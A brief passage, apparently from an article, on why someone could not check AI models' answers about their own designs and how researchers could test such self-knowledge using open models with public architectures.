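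He also had no access to the companies' designs, so he could not check whether any reply was correct. Researchers could do this with open models, whose architectures are public. They would have to ask about details that could not have appeared in the model's training data, since a correct reply could otherwise come from a published description of the model or its predecessor.
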